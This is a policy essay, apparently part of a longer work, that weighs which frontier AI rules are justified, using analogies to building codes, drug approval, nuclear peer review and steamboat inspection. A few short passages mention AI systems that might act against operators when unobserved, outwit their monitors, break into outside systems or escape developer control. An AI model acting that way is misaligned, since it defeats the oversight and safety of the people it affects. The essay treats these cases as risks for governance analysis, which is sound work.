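The probability of an AI disaster is much harder to establish than that of an earthquake. Geologists can date old earthquakes from the deposits they left and measure how fast strain is building up on a fault. They can also assume that the fault will behave over the next 50 years much as it has for thousands. AI has no such record, forecasters disagree widely about the risk, and each new generation of models changes it. The legal scholar Noam Kolt gives an example of abrupt change in *Algorithmic Black Swans* (2024), describing a model that failed completely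 at logic and maths questions, then answered nearly all of them correctly after researchers simply trained it for longer.

Any rule that depends on a particular probability is therefore harder to justify for AI. In its lack of records, frontier AI is closer to Memphis than to San Francisco, and even Memphis had three past events to argue about. But a lack of records doesn't show that the probability is negligible, and people have more reason to act early against a growing hazard than against one that has stayed the same for centuries. Without those records, the case for strict AI rules has to rest more on the remedy and its cost.

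### A hazard that people create

A building code protects only the buildings that comply with it, and it doesn't make earthquakes rarer or weaker. AI rules act on the people who create the hazard, so an effective rule could prevent a catastrophe and protect everyone, including people in countries without the rule.

AI developers also have weaker reasons to be careful than the owner of a building, who loses the building if it collapses. A developer worth $500 billion that caused $5 trillion of damage could pay for at most a tenth of it. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, adds that developers are racing for market share and that competitors benefit from safety research that one company pays for. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks and so has an interest in the article's proposal of compulsory insurance. But these weak incentives strengthen the case for some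 kind of rule, whether or not it is compulsory insurance.

Unlike earthquake faults, AI developers can respond to safety rules in ways that change the risk. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. One of them models a technology race in which investment in safety can increase the danger, because it encourages competitors to release less mature systems sooner. For example, if new safeguards halve the chance that any one release causes a disaster, but developers respond by releasing three times as many models, the total risk rises by about half. A regulator who didn't account for this response would overestimate the rule's benefit.

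### No equivalent of a ductile frame

Engineers protect a concrete column by wrapping closely spaced steel ties around its main bars. This makes the column ductile, which means it bends and cracks in strong shaking but keeps holding up the floors above. Engineers have seen such columns survive laboratory tests and real earthquakes.

Nobody has a comparable method for making a highly capable AI system safe. Kolt divides the problem into two parts. Developers must first give the system a suitable goal, because a system told to cut energy use at water treatment plants might switch off their power. They must then make sure it pursues the goal they chose, and hasn't learned to shut plants down whenever the operators won't notice.

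Tests can miss such behaviour if nobody thinks of the situation in which it appears. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) compares AI safety tests with the stress tests that financial regulators ran before the 2008 crisis. Those tests didn't include a severe enough fall in house prices.

Developers do have partial remedies, such as limiting who uses a model, watching for signs of an attack and guarding the model's files. The AI Security Institute, for example, stopped its hacking exercise within an hour of an alert. Such measures should reduce misuse, but nobody knows how well they would work against a system able to outwit the people monitoring it. The lack of a complete remedy weakens the case for strict AI rules more than any other difference from building codes, because a rule can't require developers to use a remedy that doesn't exist.

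Moderate earthquakes also test building codes repeatedly. After the 1971 San Fernando earthquake, engineers could see which structural details had failed and change the code. Developers can learn from AI incidents in a similar way, but they often replace a model within months, and a safeguard that worked on the old model may fail on the new one.

Regulators could create small tests of their own. Kolt suggests paying outsiders to find flaws in AI systems, then secretly planting flaws to see whether anyone reports them. If the outsiders found 18 of 20 planted flaws, the regulator would have some idea of how many real flaws the outsiders were missing, though real ones may be harder to find.

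### The price of delay

When a government can't make something safe, it can still forbid it. Since 1972 California has restricted new buildings on top of active faults, where the ground may tear apart. The equivalent for AI would be to stop developers from building or releasing certain models until they can show the models are safe. If every developer obeyed, this would probably remove far more risk than a testing rule, but it would also cost far more.

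Suppose a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion. A testing rule that costs $1 billion a year and removes 2% of the risk breaks even if the annual probability of catastrophe is 0.5%. A rule that delays new models, costs $500 billion a year in lost benefits and removes 80% of the risk breaks even at about 6%. On these figures, the testing rule is much easier to justify. But if testing removed only 0.1% of the risk, it would break even at 10%, and the delay would be easier to justify despite costing 500 times as much.

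AI regulators can estimate the cost of tests and paperwork, much as engineers estimated the cost of the Memphis code, but they don't know how much the tests reduce the risk.

The harm from delaying AI is also of a different kind. A stronger frame doesn't stop anyone from using a building, but people may die waiting for a medicine that a delayed AI system would have helped to discover. Kolt warns that heavy restrictions could even hold back tools for making AI safer.

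Rules for a new technology can also go out of date quickly because the technology changes, whereas earthquakes stay much the same, even though earthquake codes change as the science improves. In 1865 Britain's Parliament limited self-propelled road vehicles to four miles an hour in the country and two in towns, and required someone to walk ahead with a red flag. Legislators were thinking of steam engines that weighed up to 14 tons, but the speed limits later applied to cars weighing about one ton. Parliament didn't raise the limit to 14 miles an hour until 1896. Critics have blamed the law for Britain's slow start in making cars, though it is hard to separate its effect from other causes.

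### Developers can move

Anyone who builds flats in Memphis must follow the city's building code, but an AI developer can train a model in one country and sell access to it in another. A strict code in Memphis also protects the city's buildings even if no other city has one, whereas an AI catastrophe that starts abroad can harm people in a country with strict AI rules.

Suppose developers in one country account for 60% of the world's risk from AI, and a new rule there halves the risk from each of them, removing 30% of the total. If a third of the development then moves to a country with no rule, the rule covers only 40% of the total risk and removes 20%. If the developers who leave also become less careful, the benefit shrinks further. The possibility that development will move weakens the case for a strict rule in one country and strengthens the case for an international one.

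Frontier AI developers can't easily move or hide while their models need so much equipment and electricity. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) projects that by 2030 the largest training runs could use 5 gigawatts, about the output of five large nuclear reactors. Governments or the companies that supply computing power could notice activity on that scale. But more efficient training methods could let smaller groups build models with the same abilities.

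Countries don't always compete to have the weakest rules. Carpenter and Ezell point out that European countries once regulated medicines less strictly than the United States, then moved towards the American standard.

### Too late to wait

Earthquakes give no reliable warning, and strengthening a finished building costs far more than making it strong during construction. AI may give some warning, because testers can look for dangerous abilities before a developer releases a model. But *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) warned that such abilities can appear unexpectedly and that it is hard to keep models from spreading. Once a developer publishes a model's files, or thieves copy them, nobody can recall every copy.

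In 1980 David Collingridge described a dilemma that affects any new technology. Early on, people can easily change the technology but can't foresee the harm it will do. By the time they see the harm, so much depends on the technology that controlling it is slow and expensive. Engineers writing earthquake codes faced only the second difficulty, since they already knew what shaking does to buildings. AI regulators face both, so they have at least as much reason not to wait but know less about what to require.

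### Judging AI by its worst case

Tokson argues that governments should regulate AI before anyone can measure the risk. In Tokson's example, scientists tell a government agency that a new technology could do enormous harm. Most researchers in the field expect it to be remarkably dangerous, but they can't give a precise probability. Few people would want the agency to wait for one before acting. Tokson recommends judging policies by their worst outcomes, as maximin does, and concludes that meaningful regulation is better than either leaving AI alone or waiting to see what happens.

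The example is persuasive, but maximin doesn't support every rule that lowers risk. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, and a $10 billion rule would cut its probability by a fifth. The catastrophe could still happen, so the worst outcome is a loss of $10 trillion without the rule and $10.01 trillion with it. The rule therefore fails the maximin test. A building code can do better because a strong building may survive the earthquake, but a rule that only makes an AI catastrophe less likely doesn't reduce the loss if one happens.

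Tokson could instead use another version of maximin, which calculates the expected loss under each credible probability and picks the policy that does best under the most pessimistic one. If the most pessimistic credible probability is 5%, the expected loss is $500 billion without the rule and $410 billion with it, so the government should adopt the rule. If it is 0.4%, the losses are $40 billion and $42 billion, so the government should not. The argument then depends on which forecasts are credible. Tokson also accepts that regulation could be unjustified if the benefits it blocks probably outweigh the harms, but maximin alone does not include that comparison.

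Kolt is more moderate and rejects any version of the precautionary principle that puts safety above everything else. Kolt wants regulators to keep comparing costs and benefits but to give more weight to the worst outcomes, though Kolt doesn't say how much more.

Kolt also advises governments to use several kinds of rule that are unlikely to fail together, aimed at chip makers, cloud computing companies, developers and the businesses that use their models. This advice depends less on estimates of the risk. Suppose three safeguards each have a 30% chance of failing. If their failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%. If all three rely on the same faulty test, that chance could be close to 30%.

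Kolt also wants regulation that can keep up as AI systems become more numerous and complex, which will probably mean using AI to audit AI. That could create a common weakness of this kind if the auditing system shares the flaws of the models it checks.

### Harms nobody can foresee

Howell (2024), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, argues that rules based on managing risk can't prevent harms that nobody can know in advance. The report comes from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets. Howell accepts that some harm is inevitable while society learns about generative AI. She argues that governments should write rules for particular uses, such as medicine or lending, and make sure people can get compensation when something goes wrong. She thinks insurance would handle the uncertainty better than a general safety regime.

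According to AEI's *Harm, Safety, Effective AI Risk Management, and Regulation* (2024), a regulator can manage a harm only if it can define the harm, detect it and design a way to prevent or reduce it. The measure must also work, raise few false alarms, miss few real dangers and cost less than the harm it prevents. Earthquake engineers can meet nearly all these conditions. Regulators of general-purpose AI have trouble defining the harm, because people can use the same model in countless ways and even its developers can't fully explain its answers.

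This is a good objection to a regulator who claims to have listed every risk. It has less force when applied to dangers people can already describe, such as help with a biological weapon, since testers can look for the relevant knowledge and developers can restrict access to it. Some precautions also work without an exact forecast of the harm. A ductile frame helps in many kinds of shaking, including some the engineer never considered, and the ability to shut a model down quickly could help in many kinds of emergency.

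Compensation is a poor substitute for prevention when the harm is large enough. A bankrupt developer can't pay its victims, and the worst catastrophes might leave nobody to compensate. Insurers may not cover such harm either, since CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* reports that they are excluding AI risks from their policies. Generative AI fails three parts of the industry's usual nine-part test of whether a risk is insurable and has difficulty with five more. Trout thinks insurers could still make frontier AI safer, but only if governments required cover for catastrophes and encouraged developers to form a specialized, jointly owned insurer.

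The AEI article accepts that when a catastrophe is possible, a government should block a technology's release once "waiting and learning" is no longer prudent. It recommends comparing the worst outcome of releasing the technology with the worst outcome of withholding it. Howell's approach is therefore closer to Tokson's than it first appears, and their remaining disagreement is largely about whether waiting is still prudent.

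### Approving models like medicines

Some people want frontier models to need government approval before release, as medicines need approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A drug company must test its product, and the FDA uses the results to decide whether the company may sell it. The threat of refusal leads companies to do more tests. They also have a reason to stay on good terms with the FDA, because they will need its approval for their next drug.

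Carpenter and Ezell list the conditions that make this system work and ask whether frontier AI meets them.

| What approval needs | Medicines | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| A clearly defined product | A particular molecule | A model that others can retrain or build into new software |
| Companies the regulator can identify | The company that applies for approval | A few well-known developers, but many businesses that adapt their models |
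| Tests for known harms | Established measures of harms such as liver damage | Tests for some dangers, while others remain unknown |
| Tests the regulator can see | Registered trials in hospitals and clinics | Tests inside companies that often keep the details private |
| Development that is hard to hide | Insurers and doctors would notice an unapproved drug | The largest training runs are visible, but smaller projects may not be |

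Defining which models need approval can be difficult. A bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024 would have covered models that took more than 10^26 calculations to train and cost more than $100 million. Analysts expected the price of that much computing to fall from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million by 2029, so a model that would have been covered in 2024 could have been exempt if it were trained in 2029.

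A dangerous AI model can do harm before release if someone steals it or it escapes its developer's control, whereas a drug that fails its trials usually harms nobody. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether a regulator would also have to approve large training runs. Even an established regulator has trouble enforcing its demands. Five years after the FDA approved a group of new drugs in 2008, companies had completed only 31% of the follow-up studies they had promised.

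Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility that approval could work for AI. The first American drug law, passed in 1906, let officials remove a bad product only after it was on sale. Congress added review before sale in the 1930s and required proof of effectiveness in 1962, while doctors and statisticians were developing better trials. AI regulators might likewise start with reporting rules and learn from them. They still have much to learn. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) notes that experts disagree more about what an AI evaluation should measure than about the standards for medicines or aircraft.

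### Reactor inspectors and steamboat boilers

After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), through which experts from one company inspect other companies' reactors. Membership is voluntary, but every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs. In *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, Camacho (2026) quotes Ho Nieh, chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, as calling INPO's reviews "way more intrusive" than the commission's own.

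Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) reports that American reactors ran about 60% of the time a year after the accident and more than 90% by the late 2000s. INPO was only partly responsible for the improvement, since the NRC and the companies made other changes too. Safety and profit often went together, because even a simple emergency shutdown costs a plant about $10 million.

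In the Los Angeles Times in September 2026, David Victor, a professor of public policy who sits on an INPO advisory board, recommended a similar system for AI. A few companies build most frontier models, and their engineers know best what to look for. A serious accident at one company could also turn the public against all of them, which gives each a reason to watch the others.

Other conditions are less favourable. Most utilities served separate areas in 1979 and lost little by sharing what they knew, whereas AI developers compete for the same customers and guard their methods. INPO also had the backing of a regulator that could shut down a plant. Victor doubts that the American government can still make a credible threat to intervene in AI. Peer review now meets resistance even in the nuclear industry. Camacho found only one company that had joined INPO's scheme for reactor suppliers among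 nine companies in a federal programme for new reactors.

A government that writes safety rules before it knows what to require can end up with unreliable inspections, as the United States did with steamboats. Steamboat boilers often exploded in the early 19th century, when companies raced one another for passengers. In April 1838 an explosion on the *Moselle*, at Cincinnati, left about 150 people dead or missing. Congress passed a law that year requiring inspections, but didn't define a safe boiler. Local judges chose the inspectors, some of whom had doubtful qualifications, and standards varied from place to place.

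In 1852 Congress specified which materials builders could use for steamboat boilers, limited boiler pressure and required engineers to hold a licence. Inspectors also had to test each boiler by filling it with water under pressure. Boats became safer, but enforcement was still uneven. In 1865 the *Sultana*, badly overloaded and with a poorly repaired boiler, exploded near Memphis and killed about 1,700 people. Congress created a national inspection service in 1871.

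In some ways steamboats are a closer comparison for AI than earthquakes, because competing companies created the hazard. The vague 1838 steamboat law did little good. Regulation improved once there was a test that weak boilers would fail and a national inspection service to apply it. AI regulators don't yet have an equally good test.

Congress also took 33 years and several disasters to reach a workable system. Carpenter and Ezell favour learning from experience, but warn that the worst AI catastrophes could be hard for society to recover from. For those risks, they accept that governments may need stricter rules from the start.

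## Which rules for frontier AI can be justified now?

Governments have already passed some rules for frontier AI and are debating others that would cost thousands of times as much. Legislatures don't know how likely a catastrophe is, but they can ask how much money each rule would waste if the danger turned out to be small, and how much the rule would have to reduce the danger to be worth its cost.

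The table below gives rough answers, based on the assumptions that a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion and that each year's new models bring benefits of $200 billion a year. Holding those models back for 75 days therefore costs about $40 billion. The last column is the rule's cost divided by the $10 trillion loss.

| Rule | Assumed cost per year | Cut in the yearly chance of catastrophe needed to break even |
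|---|---|---|
| Publish safety plans and report incidents | $200 million | 1 in 50,000 |
| Outside tests and audits | $1 billion | 1 in 10,000 |
| A 75-day wait before each new generation | $40 billion | 1 in 250 |
| A halt to development | $500 billion | 1 in 20 |

### Laws already passed

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required the largest developers to publish a framework describing how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. Developers must also report serious safety incidents within 15 days, and the law protects employees who warn about dangers.

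New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must then publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. The fine for a first violation can reach $1 million. A similar Illinois law, SB 315, takes effect at the same time. From 2028 it will also require large developers to pay for an annual independent audit, which no other state had required, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

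In the European Union, developers of general-purpose models have had to document them since August 2025. Developers of the most capable models must also test them, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026.

Nearly all of these are process standards. The European duty to reduce risks comes closest to requiring a result, but it sets no numerical limit. American legislators considered stricter rules. According to Carnegie Endowment's *The State of State AI Law* (2025), the RAISE Act, as New York's legislature first passed it, would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks. The California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 would have made developers liable for critical harms and required them to have a means of shutting their models down.

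Reporting rules need very little evidence to justify them. If ten developers each spent $20 million a year on compliance, the rule would pay for itself if it prevented one $10 trillion catastrophe every 50,000 years. The reports would be useful even if no catastrophe was coming, because several years of incident counts would give AI regulators some of the kind of records that earthquake engineers already have.

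A developer can comply with such laws by publishing a poor plan and following it. The fines are also too small to matter much to the largest companies. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which is a millionth of the value of a $1 trillion company.

### The White House accord

Congress has passed no comparable law. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the accord's four layers of control. Each company monitors its models during training and use, has an internal team check the monitoring, brings in an outside auditor, and sets up an independent board committee to oversee all of this.

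The companies met officials again on 3 December and agreed on dates. By 31 December they are to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce how they will monitor their models, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company aims to have its board committee review compliance by then.

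The accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding", and Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that he also described the approach as corporate "self-policing". Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive attended the White House meeting but did not sign.

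An auditor chosen by the company is a weak safeguard unless somebody else sets the standard. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the agreement names no common auditor or testing method, so each company can choose who examines it. Turkish property developers could choose their own building inspectors for years, and some of their newer blocks still collapsed in 2023.

The government also runs a voluntary review of new models, which Trump ordered in June 2026. Developers may give officials early access for up to 30 days before a wider release. An earlier draft of the order had a 90-day window, but the White House shelved it after lobbying by Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, according to *Free to Build*, a newsletter article. The framework for these reviews is confidential, and Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked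 the president to publish it. While it stays secret, outsiders can't judge how good the reviews are, and other regulators can't learn from them.

### Outside tests and the power to block a model

Federal legislation has mostly stalled, but Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Democratic leaders want to pass an AI bill, though the White House may resist.

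One of the more detailed proposals comes from the head of a company it would regulate. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, suggested five principles for a federal law: risk assessments, outside testing and audits, evaluators working inside companies, a speed limit on AI that builds AI, and a power to hold back the most capable models. According to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*, government agencies or authorized third parties would do the testing and could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Companies would have to assess risks before training a model, using it internally or selling it. The assessments before sale matter because the models that broke into outside systems in 2026 did so while companies were still testing them.

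The value of such a rule depends on how many models are dangerous and how well the tests detect them. Suppose one new model in 100 would cause a $10 trillion catastrophe if released, and holding back a safe model costs $100 billion. Releasing every model and blocking every model would then both cost about $100 billion per model on average, so a regulator without a test has no good reason to prefer either.

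Suppose a test detects 80% of the dangerous models and wrongly fails 10% of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, it fails 8 dangerous ones and 99 safe ones. A model that fails has about a 7.5% chance of being dangerous, and one that passes has about a 0.2% chance. Blocking the models that fail saves an average of $70 billion per model tested. If the test detects only 20% of the dangerous models, the saving drops to about $10 billion.

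Blocking the models that fail the better test is worthwhile if more than about 1 model in 800 is dangerous. For the worse test, the break-even probability is about 1 in 200.

Nobody knows how good the tests for frontier models are, and tests of simpler software have missed serious faults. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes a program meant to warn hospitals about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in its maker's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It had learned to rely partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Chatbot developers have also missed obvious problems. An early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot behaved bizarrely in long conversations, apparently because nobody had expected users to have them.

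Amodei has compared the tests he wants with the inspections that aircraft must pass, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. But aircraft inspectors have decades of crashes to learn from, while evaluating frontier AI is a young discipline, as Anthropic (2026) admits in the policy framework that accompanied the comparison.

Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers at the AI Futures Project, think this makes judging models one by one hopeless. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* quotes their warning that companies would "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". Their objection is a stronger argument against trusting a model that passes than against blocking one that fails. A regulator can block a model that helps testers design a biological weapon without treating every other model as safe.

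Evaluators placed inside an AI company could catch some of what a final test misses, because they would watch how the company trains its models as well as examine the finished product. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, compares them to the supervisors that some bank regulators place alongside a bank's employees. The cost is small, and the main assumption is that companies would let the evaluators see enough.

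### Must the danger be imminent?

Two other proposals would let the government stop a model only in an emergency. One is the Frontier Act, a House bill introduced in July 2026. It would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development if that development presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

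Anthropic circulated a narrower draft in October. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that a suspension would require an imminent threat of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The threat would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Only a federal judge in Washington could order the suspension, at the Commerce Department's request.

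An imminence requirement limits abuse, but it suits only dangers that give warning. A building code with the same requirement would not apply until the ground began to shake. AI may give more warning than an earthquake, but a regulator bound by the requirement would have to assume that it does. Amodei's November principles would let regulators act earlier, when a model's abilities pass a threshold and its safeguards don't match them.

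### Waiting before a model helps build the next

Developers increasingly use their models to build new ones, a process called recursive self-improvement. Amodei believes this process has made AI advance much faster since the summer of 2026, and that it could produce new models faster than people can learn to understand and control them. He therefore proposes that developers should have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help develop its successor.

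A delay is worthwhile only if people learn from it. In September, Amodei argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time to work on alignment. He thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because models were then too weak to show the behaviour researchers needed to study.

It would take about five of the proposed 75-day waits to gain an extra year, and about ten to gain two. If critical abilities are only two or three generations away, the waits would add five to eight months. Even that assumes development stops during each wait, but a company could keep working with its older models. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety group, told TechCrunch that the proposed waits were too short and would still let progress accelerate dramatically.

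Anthropic has tried a milder version on itself. It now waits 14 days after training a model before using it for research on the next model's abilities, and it postponed the first stage of training its next flagship model by at least six weeks. It would take 26 of the 14-day waits to gain a year. These steps may still show whether researchers find anything useful in the extra time. A legislature would need that evidence before requiring a longer wait.

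### Licensing and a halt

A blocking power lets a developer release a model unless the government finds it dangerous, while licensing requires the government's approval before release. The two systems give different results when the evidence is unclear. Licensing is better if models of unknown safety are, on average, dangerous enough to be worth holding back. In the example above, they are if the chance that such a model is dangerous is more than about 1%.

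Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed something close to licensing in 2025. Their bill covers models that took more than 10^26 calculations to train, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Developers would have to submit these models to the Department of Energy for testing before release and hand over code, training data and other materials on request. Companies that released a model without taking part would pay daily fines.

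A stricter bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until comprehensive federal rules were in place. WLRN reports that a summary of the bill defined superintelligence partly as AI that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities". Models already exceed people at many tasks, so judges might have to decide how many are enough for a model to count as superintelligent.

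A halt is hard to justify if the worst case is a $10 trillion loss, because it would have to lower the yearly chance of catastrophe by five percentage points to break even. But many people who want a halt fear something much worse. If a catastrophe killed a tenth of Americans, or about 34 million people, the loss would be $340 trillion at $10 million a life. A halt would then break even if it lowered the yearly chance by about 0.15 percentage points, and a 75-day wait would break even at about 0.012 points.

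In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of a catastrophe on this scale at 12% by 2100. Spread evenly over the period, that is about 0.15% a year. At that rate, a halt would have to remove almost all of the risk to pay for itself, and the wait would have to remove about 8%. The superforecasters' median of 2.1% comes to about 0.03% a year. At that rate, a halt could not pay for itself, and the wait would have to remove about 44% of the risk. If most of the danger lies in the next ten years, the yearly figures for that decade are several times higher and both rules become easier to justify.

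A halt also has to hold in other countries. Amodei calls stopping AI development "infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and people would lose the benefits. He also believes that developers can build AI safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it changed its mind. Supporters of a halt don't share that confidence, and think that slowing development would only postpone disaster if the safety problem remained unsolved.

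### Making society harder to hurt

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, which means improving society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. In their 2025 essay, they also make reducing uncertainty a main goal of policy. They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, and argue that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

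Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call resilience the most neglected defence and want it to become central. They still include alignment research in a broad portfolio. RAND (2026) also recommends making resilience the central goal of AI policy and criticizes governments for waiting to see what AI does.

Resilience resembles a building code more closely than the other proposals because it reduces the damage without having to prevent the event. It also protects people from foreign or stolen models that domestic rules could not control. Suppose a $10 trillion catastrophe has a 0.5% chance of happening each year, for an expected loss of $50 billion a year. Measures that halved the damage would save $25 billion a year. They would also weaken the case for a strict rule, because a rule that removed a fifth of the risk would then save $5 billion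 a year instead of $10 billion.

The essay *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* answers the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks AI's unpredictable dangers justify stopping companies from selling some products. It warns that governments which neglect resilience will end up taking extraordinary measures that are more burdensome and less effective. It says they neglect resilience because the federal government is slow and officials find it easier to justify restricting a few AI companies than changing how the rest of society works. This is a serious problem for the proposal, because governments could pass rules but are unlikely to build the resilience meant to replace them.

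The 2025 essay has other weaknesses as a guide to catastrophes. Narayanan and Kapoor describe what they consider the median outcome and don't estimate probabilities, but people buy protection against outcomes far worse than the median, such as a great earthquake in San Francisco. They also say that AI's risks come mainly from deployment, but the 2026 break-ins happened before deployment. Resilience also helps little against a catastrophe that leaves nobody able to recover.

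### Preparing to regulate

Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, want governments to prepare to regulate without imposing heavy rules yet. They start from five assumptions:

- Transformative AI could arrive within about ten years.
- Its benefits will probably outweigh its risks.
- Nobody yet knows how it will develop or how best to govern it.
- It will eventually need some regulation.
- Building a capable regulator takes a long time.

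They recommend reporting rules, protection for whistleblowers, secure channels for sharing information with allies, and definitions that regulators can update quickly. They also want governments to learn to test models and to help companies protect them from theft. Winter and Bullock object that the precautionary principle gives little guidance about what to regulate, and that strict rules may drive development to countries with less oversight.

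Most of the cost would fall on taxpayers. IFP, a think tank, recommends a budget of at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that evaluates frontier models. That spending would be worthwhile if it lowered the yearly chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe by 1 in 119,000. The office would be useful even if the danger proved small, since its tests could show that stricter rules were unnecessary.

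Winter and Bullock go too far in claiming that almost anything that slightly improves the odds is worth its cost. The same reasoning would justify a halt, which they want to avoid. Their list also includes mandatory testing, which could burden developers more than the "negligible" amount they promise.

### Can the evidence arrive in time?

Gathering evidence first and writing binding rules later works only if there is enough time for both. In January 2026, Amodei recommended starting with transparency laws. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* argued that this didn't fit his own forecast of powerful AI within one or two years. California passed SB 53, a relatively light law, in September 2025, almost three years after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. At that pace, Congress could hardly be expected to pass a strict law in less than a year.

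*Policy on the AI Exponential*, which Amodei published in June, made a similar point about slow institutions. In four years, AI models had gone from barely writing a line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. By then Amodei was also asking for mandatory outside tests, and by September he was asking for a slower pace.

A hurried law can also do harm. Amodei had warned in January that overly prescriptive rules might become "safety theater", with companies following procedures that protect nobody. A legislature can reduce the conflict between acting in time and waiting for evidence by creating the regulator and its powers in advance. If a dangerous ability is two years away and a new law takes three, even a legislature that starts now will act a year too late. A regulator that already has the power and can write a rule in six months could wait 18 months for more evidence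 and still act in time. This works only if Congress grants the power before the evidence is clear, and some legislators will see that as the strict rule they wanted to postpone.

### What 24 experts thought

*Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) reports a RAND study in which 24 American experts on AI and policy judged 11 kinds of legal and policy measure. The researchers used the Delphi method, in which a panel answers the same questions over several rounds so that members can reconsider their answers. They held three rounds in January and February 2025.

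The experts were not very optimistic about any of the measures, and by the end they had become more sceptical that most were feasible. They thought the two most promising were incentives to find and disclose risks, and voluntary safety standards. They rated mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on particular actors lowest. They also thought Congress was unlikely to pass comprehensive measures within five to ten years.

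These results are weaker evidence against strict rules than they seem. The experts judged each measure's feasibility as well as its desirability, and a rule that would work can be infeasible because legislators won't pass it. The panel was small, and it met more than a year before models broke into other companies' systems. Illinois passed a law requiring audits 17 months later. The experts' favourite measures are also compatible with stricter ones. Romanosky and colleagues suggest protecting researchers from lawsuits when they look for dangers, which would improve the evidence for any later rule.

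### Rules written by the companies they bind

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains enough influence over its regulator to turn the rules in its favor. AI developers have given critics reasons to worry about it. Anthropic's October draft would have overridden some state laws and barred every other federal agency from suspending a model. It also would have let developers pay their own evaluators, provided the payment didn't depend on the result. In a post quoted by Common Dreams, Charlie Bullock, who co-wrote *Radical Optionality*, said that this was the only federal bill Anthropic had supported and that it did none of the sensible things in Amodei's November essay.

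Trump has asked when an industry's leaders ever called for regulation that would ruin them. They might do so if the rules would hurt their competitors more. But the New York law spares most small competitors, because it applies only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. Regulatory capture is more likely here through a law that locks in weak standards for the whole country.

In June, one frontier developer proposed that Congress copy the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law and then stop states from making their own, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026). A draft House bill would also bar states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. In his November essay, Amodei instead calls for a federal minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and he doesn't want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits. Mowshowitz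 (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with him on both points but doubts that careful management can make the risk acceptable.

A rule isn't wrong just because a company would benefit from it. Legislators still need engineers who understand the models, and most of those engineers work for developers. Legislators can limit developers' influence by having the government choose the evaluators, publishing the test methods and funding the tests through a mandatory fee on every developer.

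### Undoing a mistake

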